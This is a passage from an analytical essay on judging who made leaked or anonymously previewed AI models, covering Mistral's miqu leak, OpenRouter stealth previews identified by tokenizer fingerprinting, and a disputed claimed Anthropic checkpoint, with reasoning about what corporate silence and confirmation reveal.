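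Mensch is more believable in general because an awkward detail that nobody had forced Mistral to disclose turned out to be correct. I would not put too much weight on this, because an expert could have guessed the detail from the model's size and layout, although a guess would have been a strange thing to volunteer.

### What Mistral lost and gained by confirming

Mensch's post at first looks like a plain statement against interest. Mistral admitted that it had lost control of a model it had given to customers. Seven weeks after telling the public that Mixtral beat Llama 2 70B on most benchmarks, it also admitted that it had built this model on a competitor's.

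But Mistral had already suffered much of this harm by 31 January. Users were calling miqu a Mistral leak, and some believed it was Mistral Medium, which would have meant that anyone could download the company's best product for free. Mensch couldn't remove the files from circulation, but he could replace the rumour with a more favourable account, in which the files were old and the company had made progress since.

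The story also worked as advertising. VentureBeat inferred from the words "stay tuned" that Mistral might have a model that matched or exceeded GPT-4, and The Decoder wrote that a model on GPT-4's level was "probably to be expected". Neither outlet had test results for the new model, only results for miqu and Mensch's assurance that Mistral had improved since. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, got similar publicity in March 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the company had acknowledged its most capable model so far after an accidental data leak revealed it.

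Mistral was more guarded in 2026, when a breach gave it nothing to show off. Hackers stole about 450 of its code repositories and offered them for sale at about $25,000. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, Mistral confirmed that the attackers had contaminated a software kit that it distributes, said that its core systems and user data were unaffected, and did not confirm what data the hackers had. The cases differ because a criminal attack involves lawyers and possible duties to customers, but the contrast fits the idea that Mistral was open in 2024 partly because the leaked model was good.

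It still seems unlikely that Mistral claimed a model it hadn't trained. Mistral Medium was already doing well in public rankings, so a false claim would have brought the company some extra praise at the risk of humiliation. If a hobbyist had made miqu by merging public models, that person could have published the recipe so that others could follow it and compare the result. A hobbyist who wanted attention would have had a very good reason to do so once a well-known company took the credit. Customers who had received the real model could also have contradicted Mensch. There is no sign that either happened.

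Mensch was also in a position to know. Three days is long enough for a chief executive to ask the people who trained the model and to have somebody compare the leaked files with the company's own, though Mensch did not say whether anyone had made that comparison. The claim that Mistral trained miqu is still well supported, because it would be false only if Mensch told a pointless and easily exposed lie or made a bad mistake when he could have checked.

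### The claims that rest on Mistral's word

The same reasoning supports the rest of the post much less strongly. If Mistral trained miqu but finished it in December rather than September, few people outside the company would know, and none could prove it. Mistral also had an obvious motive to make the model sound older, since an older model would mean that the company had lost less and that its unreleased work was better.

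The match with Llama 2 limits how much Mensch could have exaggerated miqu's age. Nobody outside Meta is likely to have started from Llama 2 before its release in July 2023, so miqu was at most about six months old when it leaked. By Mensch's own account, it was about four months old. Whether that counts as "old" is a matter of opinion, even in a fast-moving field.

The story about the customer's employee is harder to assess. It suited Mistral because it put the blame on another company. Mensch's remark about distributing the model "quite openly" made the lapse sound even less serious. He did not name the customer or the employee. But leaks through early users are common, and LLaMA leaked this way in 2023. When outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that thousands of people at the 40 chosen companies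 probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable.

No direct evidence has ever supported the theory that Mistral leaked the model on purpose. The torrent links that inspired the theory are a poor precedent, since Mistral posted them under its own name. A company staging a leak for publicity would also have had little reason to reveal that the admired model was derived from one of Meta's. But nothing public disproves the theory. Mensch would have written much the same post if it were true, so the post barely helps to decide between a deliberate leak and a leak by a careless customer.

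Mistral could in principle have used a watermark to trace the leaked file to a customer. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the owner puts a different mark in each customer's copy before handing it over, then reads the mark in any leaked copy to identify the customer. If Mistral did this, it would explain how Mensch could point to a customer within days, but he did not claim that it had. Mistral would still have needed the customer's help or a confession to identify the employee responsible, because this kind of mark identifies only the customer.

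A watermark from 2023 may also not have survived in the leaked files. Most methods train the model to give odd replies to a few secret prompts, and *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* warns that quantization often destroys the effect of this training. Mistral may have used a sturdier method, or added the watermark after quantizing the copy it gave customers. It published no way to detect the watermark, understandably, since anyone who can detect one has a better chance of removing it. But this secrecy also meant that Mistral could have safely made the claim even if it were false, and the claim would still have frightened other customers who were thinking of sharing their copies.

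### "Might consider attribution"

An account named arthurmensch submitted a pull request on the model's Hugging Face page titled "might consider attribution". A pull request is a proposed edit that a repository's owner can accept or refuse. VentureBeat and The Decoder both described it as a comment by Mensch, and reported that he did not ask for the model's removal. Miqudev accepted the edit, and the *miqu 70b* page then opened with the words "Leaked from" and an enormous letter M made of block characters, apparently Mistral's logo. This increased the model's description from 491 bytes to 8.53 kilobytes.

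Mensch's joking edit is better evidence than it might seem. His post on X had not named miqu or linked to it, so readers had to infer which leaked model he meant. The edit removed that doubt by putting Mistral's mark on the page where people were downloading the files. It also came from the chief executive's own account, whereas Meta's notice about LLaMA came from a contractor. But Mensch made no sworn statement, and asking for credit was in Mistral's interest, since everyone who came to download an admired model would now see that it was Mistral's.

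Miqudev's acceptance of the edit adds a little more evidence. The uploader presumably knew where the files came from and agreed to a label giving that origin, but a hoaxer would gladly have accepted the same edit.

Mistral did not demand a takedown, and people drew different conclusions from this. In *Ethical issue(s)*, another discussion on Hugging Face, one user asked for the model's removal out of respect for Mistral. Others replied that "mistral seems to not care", and some promised to upload the files again if they disappeared. In the *Performance* discussion, a user argued that Mistral could not have the model removed because nobody can copyright weights. This explanation is weak, since doubt about copyright did not stop Meta from sending notices in 2023. Mistral more probably saw that removal would fail and would annoy the developers who liked its free models. A company that had leaked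 the model deliberately would also have left it up, so the lack of a takedown demand does not help identify the leaker.

Miqudev was still maintaining the repository on 4 February and that day closed *455*, an edit proposed by a user called myzz, without accepting it. About a year after the leak, all three of miqudev's model files were still online.

By then other users had built on them. 152334H's licence for the converted copy forbade merging the model with others and carried the line "Copyright (c) 2024 152334H", although 152334H had not trained the model and openly described the file as a conversion of miqu. *miqu-1-103b-GGUF* describes a larger model that a user called wolfram made by stacking overlapping blocks of miqu's layers, and it credits Mistral with the "original (unreleased) model". That credit presumably relies on Mensch's post and edit, so it is not separate evidence.

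## Anonymous previews that their developers later claimed, 2026

Several companies, most of them Chinese, ran anonymous previews of their models in 2026 and later identified themselves. They chose when to release the models and when to claim them, whereas Arthur Mensch had to answer questions about miqu because somebody else had put it online. Their later claims make it possible to check the guesses that outsiders had made in the meantime.

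### How a platform hides a model's maker

OpenRouter is an online marketplace that passes users' requests to models from many companies. Users can normally see which company's model they are using. In OpenRouter's Stealth Program, the developer runs the model on its own service and OpenRouter forwards requests to it, but users see only a code name.

OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026) gives users free access to a model for a limited time. In return, the developer receives their prompts and the model's replies, and may in some cases use them for training. OpenRouter may keep the developer's name secret if the developer asks. The agreement covers models "developed by, or licensed to" the company that offers them, so OpenRouter could know who supplies a model without knowing who trained it.

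Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025) describes how OpenRouter prepared an unreleased OpenAI model for an anonymous preview in about a day. OpenRouter's staff rewrote the error messages, which each company formats differently, and changed the reply identifiers, because OpenAI's begin with a recognisable prefix. They left other clues, such as the way the model splits up text, and enthusiasts soon spotted them, as the staff had expected. They wanted the disguise to hold well enough for a two-week trial, so that OpenAI could choose when to announce the model.

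Anonymous previews are older than OpenRouter's program. Willison (2024) quoted a policy from LMSYS, a group that ran public comparisons of chatbots. The policy let developers test unreleased models under hidden names.

A company has several commercial reasons to preview a model anonymously. GeekPark's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), a Chinese overview of such previews, argues that many developers abroad have heard of China's AI companies but never tried their models, and that a free anonymous model gets them to try one. Users also judge the results without being swayed by the company's name, and their activity helps the company decide what to charge and whom to sell to. The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* adds that a company can watch how the model performs before deciding what to say about it. If it performs badly, the company can presumably say nothing.

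### Five previews and the guesses about them

| Code name | Appeared in 2026 | Leading guess and its basis | Who confirmed it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | 6 February | Z.ai's GLM-5, from the way it split text, its style and the timing (right) | Z.ai, 11 February |
| Hunter Alpha | 11 March | DeepSeek's V4, from its size, context length and knowledge cutoff (wrong) | Xiaomi, 18 March |
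| HappyHorse | April | GeekPark mentions none | Alibaba, a few days after people began discussing it |
| Elephant Alpha | April | GeekPark mentions none | Now known to be Ling-2.6-flash, from Ant Group; GeekPark gives no date |
| Ox Alpha | 20 August | A GLM model from Z.ai, from the way it split text and its error messages (right) | Z.ai, 26 August |

HappyHorse is a video-generation model that Alibaba tested on a public ranking run by the firm Artificial Analysis, where it briefly ranked first. The other four are language models that appeared on OpenRouter.

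People first suggested that Pony Alpha was DeepSeek's V4, xAI's Grok 4.2 or a version of Claude, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026). Two days after the model appeared, a blogger called davedean (2026), in *Identifying Pony Alpha*, used only a text box to test its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the tokens a model reads. Developers tend to use their own tokenizers and keep them for years.

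OpenRouter reports how many tokens each request uses, including any hidden instructions. To count only the tokens in a test string, davedean sent a short message with and without the string and subtracted one count from the other. The blogger then ran the same strings through the public tokenizers of four model families. The tokenizer of GLM-4, an earlier Z.ai model, gave the same count as Pony Alpha on 16 of 17 strings, compared with 11 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 10 each for DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.

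Those scores understate the difference, because six of the strings gave the same count under all four tokenizers. On the remaining 11, GLM-4 matched 10 times and none of the others matched more than five times. A 15-digit number, for example, came to nine tokens in Pony Alpha and GLM-4 but to five or 15 in the others. GLM-4's one miss was a row of three emoji. According to davedean, this suggested a newer version of the tokenizer and so supported the guess, although a failed prediction would normally count against it.

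As davedean acknowledged, the test identifies a family of tokenizers, not a particular model. Identifying the model as GLM-5 relied on reports that Z.ai would release GLM-5 that month. Another company could also have fine-tuned one of Z.ai's published models, and the fine-tuned model would have split text in the same way. The tokenizer was therefore good evidence of a connection with Z.ai, and Z.ai's confirmation three days later settled who had trained the model.

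### Hunter Alpha, 11 to 18 March

Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, listed with a trillion weights and a context length (the amount of text it could take in at once) of a million tokens. Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* reported that the model's replies described it as a Chinese model with training data up to May 2025. DeepSeek's chatbot gave the same cutoff. Chinese media had been predicting a similar size and context length for DeepSeek's next model, V4, and a release as early as April.

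These clues were weaker than they looked, because the predictions about V4 were rumours and any large developer might choose a trillion weights or a million tokens of context. As an invented example, suppose V4 was certain to have all these features and one in three of the other plausible models had them too. The likelihood ratio would then be 3, which would raise an observer's probability that the preview was V4 from 30% to only 56%.

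Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, told Reuters that the strongest signal was the way the model reasoned, because a reasoning style is hard to disguise. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, disagreed. Ozkul found that Hunter Alpha handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's existing models and showed signs of a different internal design, and concluded that it was probably not V4.

Another theory was that Hunter Alpha came from Z.ai. Intelligibberish's *Hunter and Healer Alpha* (2026) pointed out that the model came from the same anonymous OpenRouter account as Pony Alpha. But a shared account is weak evidence, because OpenRouter groups unrelated companies' previews together. Its September list, *Stealth*, puts models by Z.ai, MiniMax and a company called Unbiased under one label.

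Neither DeepSeek nor OpenRouter responded to Reuters' requests for comment. On 18 March the AI team at Xiaomi, a company best known for phones and electric cars, announced that Hunter Alpha was an "early internal test build" of its new model, MiMo-V2-Pro. Xiaomi's shares rose by as much as 5.8% the next day, according to Reuters' *Mystery AI Model Was Xiaomi's, Not DeepSeek's* (2026). Xiaomi must have chosen to release the model anonymously, but the team's head, Luo Fuli, called the launch "a quiet ambush" and wrote that the company had not planned it as one.

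Luo, one of Hunter Alpha's makers, had earlier worked at DeepSeek and helped build its R1 model. That might explain why Hunter Alpha's reasoning reminded Dewhurst of DeepSeek, though nobody seems to have tested the idea.

Xiaomi's word alone would be weak evidence, because it had plenty to gain from claiming a popular model. But a false claim would have been reckless, since the real developer could have exposed it at once and OpenRouter knew where it had been sending the requests. GeekPark reports that OpenRouter's page for Hunter Alpha now describes it as a forerunner of Xiaomi's model. OpenRouter is a second source with some knowledge of its own, although it knows first-hand who supplied the model, not necessarily who made it.

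In August, after the guess had been corrected, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, still mistakenly referred to Hunter Alpha as the debut of DeepSeek's V4.

### Ox Alpha, 20 to 26 August

Ox Alpha attracted much more attention. It could handle text, images and video. OpenCode, a coding tool that also offered the model, advertised capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day. OpenRouter stated in its listing, *Ox Alpha*, that it was not the model's "developer, owner, or provider". This was in effect a denial, and it was believable because OpenRouter had no obvious reason to disown a model that was bringing it so much traffic.

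Many people suspected Z.ai from the start because of Pony Alpha. But somebody who examined the tokenizer thought it was OpenAI's cl100k_base and suggested Microsoft's forthcoming MAI model instead. Others proposed Xiaomi or DeepSeek, and vague posts by Google employees led some to expect a new Gemini. Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*, quoted the analyst Andrew Curran, who said that first weekend that people seemed "less sure of anything" than the night before.

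Technical evidence soon pointed more firmly to Z.ai. Riley (2026), in *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha*, described a tool by the developer unclecode that sends nine test requests to an unknown model and compares its responses with those of known models. Ox Alpha matched Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on six of the nine, including all four that counted tokens. No candidate from another company matched on more than two of those four. The research firm CTGT then ran 11 token-counting tests using Thai, Korean, Arabic, emoji and other text, and all 11 matched the GLM-5 series, according to The Next Web.

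The cl100k_base theory was a reasonable mistake, because developers can build a new tokenizer on the vocabulary of an older public one, and the two then split a lot of ordinary text identically. Tests on text in several writing systems are more likely to show a difference.

CTGT found other similarities between Ox Alpha and Z.ai's service. Ox Alpha accepted a temperature (the setting for how random replies are) of at most 1.0, which matched Z.ai's documented range and ruled out Google, OpenAI and xAI. It also returned an unusual error message that Z.ai's own service produces. OpenRouter had rewritten such messages for OpenAI's preview in 2025, so either nobody rewrote them this time or the rewriting was incomplete. These two clues are not fully independent, because the same server software could produce both. As unclecode warned, matching fingerprints "prove shared infrastructure, not identity".

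The developer also gave the model a hidden instruction about its identity. DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM* published the instruction, which required the model to identify itself only as "ox-alpha", from "an undisclosed organization". This amounted to a refusal to comment, since it withheld the maker's name without giving a false one. In one exchange the model still identified itself as GLM, made by Z.ai. That was correct, but how a model identifies itself is weak evidence of its origin, because a model distilled from another may repeat the other's name.

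On Wednesday 26 August, Z.ai confirmed to Bloomberg that Ox Alpha was a new GLM model and promised to release its weights that night. The company was responding to Bloomberg's inquiries, according to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site. In its launch post, *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*, Z.ai described the model as "Previously previewed as Ox Alpha" and linked to the weights.

The weights appeared on time. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) reported the same day that they were on Hugging Face. On its page there, Z.ai asks anyone who downloaded the model before 12:30 a.m. Beijing time to replace one accompanying file, so people already had it by then.

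It is less certain that the released weights match the preview, because nobody seems to have published a formal comparison. The released model has 320 billion weights, accepts text, images and video, and has the same limits on prompt and reply length as Ox Alpha. The length limits are weak evidence because GLM-5.3 has them too, but the public version of GLM-5.3 lacked image and video input. One user complained on Hugging Face that replies from Z.ai's platform contained stray line breaks, which had not appeared with Ox Alpha. The user thought this was a bug in the platform, and the line breaks would be poor evidence of different weights. In *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, Raschka accepts that the two are the same model, but he describes the structure of the released files, which nobody could inspect during the preview.

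*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) proposes identifying a hosted model from its single-token output distribution, meaning how often it gives each possible one-token answer. Anyone who had recorded these frequencies from Ox Alpha could later have done a proper test by running the released weights on their own machines, with the same settings, and comparing the results. Nobody could collect new data from Ox Alpha after the preview closed.

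Even without such a test, Z.ai's claim is very hard to doubt. The tokenizer and the service's behaviour had pointed to Z.ai before it spoke. If another company had made Ox Alpha, it would have had to stay silent while a competitor took credit for the most popular model on OpenRouter. Z.ai also repeated the claim to investors on 31 August. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives Ox-Alpha as the test codename of GLM-5.3-Flash and reports that users put more than 62 trillion tokens through it in six days. The filing also comes from Z.ai, so it isn't independent confirmation, but a false statement to shareholders would have more serious consequences for the company than a false post on X.

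The released weights also help rule out a competing claim. A company called Era Logic published a Hugging Face page, *ox alpha* (2026), with files it presented as the model on OpenRouter. The page described about 800 billion weights at roughly 1.58 bits each, in 100 gigabytes of files. Z.ai's model has well under half as many weights. Era Logic's figures also appear inconsistent, since 800 billion weights at that precision would need about 158 gigabytes.

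### What silence and confirmation were worth

For a week, neither Xiaomi, which had made Hunter Alpha, nor DeepSeek, which had not, commented on the model. A developer running an anonymous preview will almost certainly stay silent until launch, and a wrongly suspected company usually has no pressing reason to speak. The likelihood ratio of silence is therefore very close to 1. It is closer than for the closed firm in the invented example, which sometimes confirmed a leak. OpenRouter also didn't respond, but its silence was even less informative because it offers the same secrecy to every developer in the program. Silence after an alleged leak is different because the developer has no launch date on which it plans to speak.

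A denial from DeepSeek would have been much stronger evidence. A company that plans to claim a model within days can hardly deny making it, because its own launch would expose the lie. DeepSeek may have seen no need to deny the rumour, as being credited with an impressive model did it little harm.

The developers confirmed their models when it suited them. Z.ai identified Pony Alpha on the day it released GLM-5, and its shares rose 34% that day. Xiaomi identified its preview when it launched MiMo-V2-Pro. Z.ai confirmed Ox Alpha in reply to a question from Bloomberg, but the weights were due out that night and the company's half-year results five days later, so the question probably brought the news forward by a few hours at most. The wait of five to seven days in these cases reflects the companies' launch plans, and an observer can't use it to judge how sure to be about who made a model.

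These confirmations are strong evidence because outsiders could check them. Otherwise, the large profit they brought ought to make them weak evidence, as with the small firm seeking investors discussed earlier. The best check is for the developer to release the weights, since anyone can then compare the model's replies with saved replies from the preview. This works less well for Hunter Alpha, which Xiaomi described as an early build. A finished model may answer differently from an early version, so a poor match would not refute Xiaomi's claim.

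Control of the service is another check. While Ox Alpha had no acknowledged owner, other people built websites that passed users' questions to it. Netcraft's *Nobody Claimed Ox Alpha, So Its Impersonators Went Unchallenged* (2026) counted 80 new web addresses containing the name in six days. One of them was Google's top result for the model. Like the owner of an unnamed leaked model, Z.ai could not have demanded their removal without identifying itself.

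When Z.ai made its announcement, the free preview on OpenRouter shut down and these sites stopped working. Netcraft inferred that the sites had no connection with the developer and had only been relaying its service. The shutdown is also modest evidence for Z.ai's claim. An outsider could not have arranged it, but OpenRouter can end a preview itself, and OpenCode had promised only a week of free access, which was due to run out the next day.

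OpenRouter's pages are less reliable for identifying Ox Alpha's developer than they were for Hunter Alpha's. The site's list of anonymous models from late September names the makers of two newer previews but still describes Ox Alpha's developer as anonymous, a month after Z.ai claimed the model. Presumably nobody had updated the entry.

These previews are an imperfect guide to leaks. The developer of a hosted model can change its hidden instructions, disguise its error messages or even substitute a different model halfway through the preview, whereas a leaked file stays the same. The developer of a leaked model may also never want to claim it, so outsiders cannot count on learning who made it within a week.

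The table is also a biased sample, because it contains only models that a developer later claimed. Outsiders got two of the three recorded guesses right, but nobody can check a guess about a preview whose developer withdrew it without claiming it. Developers are most likely to abandon previews that did badly, and fewer people would have put time into identifying those by counting tokens. The success rate for anonymous models in general could therefore be much lower.

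## An alleged Anthropic checkpoint and the meaning of silence, 2026

By 1 November 2026 Hugging Face was hosting *numbat*, a repository by a user called burner22, who described its contents as an unfinished Anthropic model. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so a genuine copy could only have come from a leak or theft. Neither Anthropic nor Hugging Face appears to have commented publicly on the files. Readers can infer almost nothing from a developer's silence during an anonymous preview, because the developer is waiting for its launch. Anthropic had no such launch to wait for, and when its drafts and source code leaked in March, it answered reporters within a day.

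### The files and the claim

The model supposedly has about 14 trillion weights in 114 layers. It is a mixture of experts, with many small networks (here 1,224), and it sends each token to only a few of them. The weights fill 772 files totalling 7.72 terabytes, about 35 times the size of the LLaMA set that leaked in 2023. burner22 wrote that the files came from the training run for Anthropic's next "Mythos-class" model, at step 1,830,000 of about 1.96 million, and that Anthropic's testers had compressed this copy to run evaluations on it. The uploader would not explain how the files had got out.

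The story soon reached the Chinese press. On 3 November, 凤凰网 published *Anthropic 14万亿参数神级模型泄露！6个月内杀死视频、图像模型* (2026), whose headline presented the leak of a "godlike" 14-trillion-parameter model as fact. Further down, the article said that no independent check had shown the weights to be Anthropic's. Most of it covered rumours about another unreleased model, Fable 5.5, which had briefly appeared in a Microsoft catalogue in October. Many people were looking for signs of a new Claude, so a hoaxer would have had a ready audience.

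### What an outsider could have made up

Under the heading "Why believe this?", burner22 pointed to the codename, the architecture and the consistency of the files. The table lists these reasons, some other details from the description and two more informative tests, sorted by what a hoaxer would need to produce each one.

| Evidence | What a hoaxer would need |
|---|---|
| The codename "numbat" | The Claude Code source that leaked in March 2026 |
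| A plausible architecture | Published research |
| Files that agree with one another | One program that writes them all |
| A training log and test scores | A text editor, though Anthropic's staff might spot mistakes |
| The number of chips needed to hold the model | The size of the files and the chip's published memory |
| Fluent text when somebody runs the model | A trained model, though a disguised public one would do |
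| A tokenizer that matches Claude's token counts | Inside access, or a long effort to reconstruct the tokenizer |

The codename Numbat is real. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Suffers Two Data Exposures in Five Days* listed it among the model names in the leaked code, and burner22 quoted a comment from a file called prompts.ts: "Remove this section when we launch numbat." The quotation fits the file, since Ralabs' *What Anthropic accidentally taught us about building with AI* reports that it contains many comments tagged for model launches. But thousands of people had been able to read that file for seven months, and a hoaxer who wanted to be believed would naturally choose a name that people could look up.

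The name may even count slightly against the claim. The Deep Dive described Numbat as an unreleased model in pre-launch testing in March, and a developer normally finishes pretraining before that stage. A mid-pretraining checkpoint would therefore be more than seven months old, unless Anthropic had reused the name. This objection isn't strong either, because the comment in prompts.ts shows only that somebody expected to launch a model called numbat at some point.

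The architecture proves little because Anthropic has not published the design of its models, so outsiders don't know what to expect of the next one. burner22 combined two techniques for relating the words in a text to one another, Gated DeltaNet and multi-head latent attention. 凤凰网 guessed that the combination was Anthropic's secret recipe, but researchers elsewhere had already published both techniques.

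According to burner22, the testers needed about 85 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips just to hold the weights. This sounds like inside knowledge, but anyone could get a number near 85 by dividing the size of the files by the memory of one chip. The detail is also a little odd, because the files use NVFP4, a number format that NVIDIA introduced with its Blackwell chips. Amazon's chips could still store such files and unpack the numbers in software, so the mismatch is only a reason for some doubt.

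burner22 put most weight on consistency: the compressed numbers decode correctly, the file sizes add up, and the accompanying code has a place for every table of weights. Any program that fills tables with numbers and then compresses them properly will pass those tests. The joke repository *vacuum-16t* contains 16.5 trillion weights, all of them zero, and its files pass the format's checks too. Its creator had to send only about 692 kilobytes to make a model of 8.25 terabytes, because Hugging Face transfers identical blocks of data once. A hoaxer using random numbers would have to upload far more, or else repeat the same random block many times, but even a full upload takes patience and storage space, not access to Anthropic.

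Comparing tokenizers would be a better test. burner22 included a tokenizer with 131,072 tokens, and Anthropic's service reports how many tokens a text uses, so anyone could repeat the comparison that davedean made for Pony Alpha. Anthropic does not publish the tokenizer of its current models, so a close match would be hard to fake. A mismatch would be less informative, since a new model can have a new tokenizer. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for numbat.

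### 6.8 trillion weights or 14 trillion

Some users objected that Hugging Face's automatic count, displayed beside the files, was only 6.8 trillion weights. The way the weights are stored and counted accounts for most of the gap. According to *vacuum-16t*, Hugging Face takes its count from the start of each file, where the uploader lists the dimensions of the tables inside, and never reads the weights themselves. NVFP4 uses 4 bits for each weight, so an 8-bit byte holds two weights, as a reply in *Parameter Count & Shape Discrepancies in 4-bit vs. Higher bit LLM models*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, points out. A tool that counts each byte as one weight will find about half as many weights as the model has.

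The size of the files also supports burner22's figure. For every 16 weights, NVFP4 stores an extra 8-bit number, called a scale, by which the software multiplies them. NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* puts the total cost at 4.5 bits per weight, so

7.72 trillion bytes × 8 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 13.7 trillion weights

which is close enough to "about 14 trillion".

The displayed count fits less well. Packed in pairs, 13.7 trillion weights would take up 6.86 trillion bytes, very close to the 6.8 trillion on the page, but Hugging Face probably counts the scales too, which would raise the total. It displays 397 billion for NVIDIA's version of DeepSeek-R1, which is in the same format and has 671 billion weights. Packing those in pairs would give about 336 billion, and the scales would add another 42 billion. Weights that NVIDIA left uncompressed could account for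 the rest.

If Hugging Face also counted numbat's scales, each weight would add 1/2 + 1/16 = 0.5625 to the count, so a count of 6.8 trillion would mean about 12.1 trillion weights. Those would need only 6.8 terabytes, leaving 0.9 terabytes unexplained. Storing some of the weights at 16 bits would explain the extra space but lower the total to about 11.4 trillion. Alternatively, the upload may have been unfinished. burner22 wrote that the files were still arriving, and 6.8 trillion is 88% of the 7.7 trillion that Hugging Face would display for a complete set.

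So the low count doesn't show that the checkpoint is fake, though it leaves a discrepancy of around 2 trillion weights that somebody with the complete files could check. The agreement between 7.72 terabytes and 14 trillion weights is only weak support for burner22's claim, because anyone inventing a model could have done the same calculation.

### The random-number objection

Other users said that parts of the weights matched the output of a random number generator. If true, this would severely undermine the claim that the checkpoint came from Anthropic, but nobody seems to have published an analysis naming the generator and the tables that matched.

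A computer's random number generator starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Anyone who guesses both the generator and the seed can therefore reproduce "random" data exactly. *The Sherlock Holmes of Science Sleuths?* (Neuroskeptic, 2026) describes an anonymous commenter who used this method on a *Nature Biomedical Engineering* paper on brain scans. The commenter's generated values were almost identical to the published ones and in the same order.

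To test numbat, someone would generate random numbers with a common software library, compress them to NVFP4 and compare them with one of the tables. If each weight had a one-in-eight chance of matching by accident (an invented figure), the chance of 100 matching in a row would be about 1 in 10⁹⁰. An accidental match would still be extremely unlikely after trying four billion seeds, so a long match would almost certainly not be a coincidence.

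A match across ordinary layers would show that nobody had trained them. burner22 could point out that real models also begin as random numbers, but the checkpoint supposedly comes from 93% of the way through its training run, by which time training should have changed nearly all the weights. A few tables might keep their starting values if the developer had frozen them or the model never used them.

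Weights that merely look random would be much weaker evidence, because a trained model's individual weights often follow a bell curve much like that of the random numbers it started from. Training also affects how the weights relate to one another. For instance, in the table that assigns a row of numbers to each token, related words tend to end up with similar rows. Checking this requires only the tokenizer and a small part of the 7.72 terabytes.

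Running the whole model is harder, but a company could do it. NVIDIA lists one of its large server racks as having 40 terabytes of memory. burner22 warned users to expect raw output because the model had received no training as an assistant. That lack of training would explain rambling or unhelpful answers, but a model so near the end of pretraining should still write fluent sentences. If numbat produced gibberish on correctly working software, the claim would be very hard to defend.

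### Why silence can look like an admission

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave the classic argument for treating silence as bad news. Suppose that sellers have goods whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each seller can either prove the quality for free or stay silent, but cannot fake the proof. If buyers assume that a silent seller's goods are average, at 50, every seller with goods above 50 will speak up. The remaining silent sellers' goods then average 25, so those with goods above 25 gain by speaking too. This process, called unravelling, continues until only the sellers with the worst goods stay silent, so buyers are right to assume the worst of anyone who says nothing.

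By this argument, a firm's silence about a leak shows guilt only if a wrongly suspected firm could prove its innocence. A developer can seldom prove that it did *not* train a model without opening its private records. A denial without proof is much closer to cheap talk, because a guilty firm could issue the same denial.

Unravelling also fails when the firm may not know the truth. Suppose a firm finds out with probability *k* whether a leak is real, denies the leak if it knows it is fake, and otherwise says nothing. The firm is then always silent about a real leak and is silent about a fake one with probability 1 − *k*, so silence favours the leak being real by a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − *k*). The ratio is infinite when *k* is 1, which is complete unravelling, but it is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 2 when *k* is 0.5.

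If the numbat files are fake, ignorance is a poor explanation for Anthropic's silence, because its staff would know at once whether they had ever trained a model with 114 layers and 1,224 experts. Confirming a real leak might take longer, because staff would want to compare the files with their own and find out how they were copied.

The drawbacks of answering explain the silence better. A denial would tell people about a hoax they had never heard of, and reporters would ask what numbat really was. If Anthropic replied that its next model was smaller, or had a different design, it would give competitors information and get nothing in return. The benefit of a denial depends on how many people believe the rumour. On 1 November the repository had 68 likes and Hugging Face's counter showed 5,846 downloads, few of which could have been complete copies. A company can reasonably ignore a story that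 its customers and investors haven't noticed, whether or not it could refute it.

A firm's response to one rumour also affects how people interpret its response to the next. If a firm faces ten reports of leaks, denies the nine false ones and refuses to comment on the tenth, everybody will know the tenth is true. Many organisations therefore refuse to comment on any rumour. This policy protects true secrets only if the firm also leaves false reports unanswered, including damaging ones. If it makes an exception whenever a false story becomes painful, people will learn to interpret its silence about the next painful story as confirmation. If it always follows the policy, its silence is equally likely whether a report is true or false (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the silence is not evidence either way.

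### How Anthropic handled its leaks in March

Anthropic did not follow such a policy in the spring of 2026. On 26 March, Fortune told the company that anyone could search a store of nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. That day, Nolan reported, Anthropic closed the store to the public and blamed "human error" in setting up its publishing software. It called the files early drafts. A spokesperson went further and confirmed that the company was testing the new model with customers.

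The second leak came the following Tuesday, 31 March. An update to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, included a file that pointed to the tool's complete source code. According to The Deep Dive, the security researcher Chaofan Shou posted the link at 4:23 a.m. Eastern time, and within hours developers had copied about 512,000 lines across GitHub. Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day, saying that a release had included "some internal source code", that no sensitive customer data was involved, and that the cause was a packaging mistake, "not a security breach" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). The leak did not include Claude's weights.

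Anthropic sent GitHub takedown notices for the code, but too late to contain it. The effort also removed legitimate copies of other public code by mistake, an error Anthropic reversed. In *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code Was NOT An April Fools'*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Thompson treats the notices as evidence that the leak was neither intentional nor a joke. The notices suggest that the company wanted the copies gone, but they cannot show that the code was its real product, since Anthropic would also have owned a decoy written by its staff.

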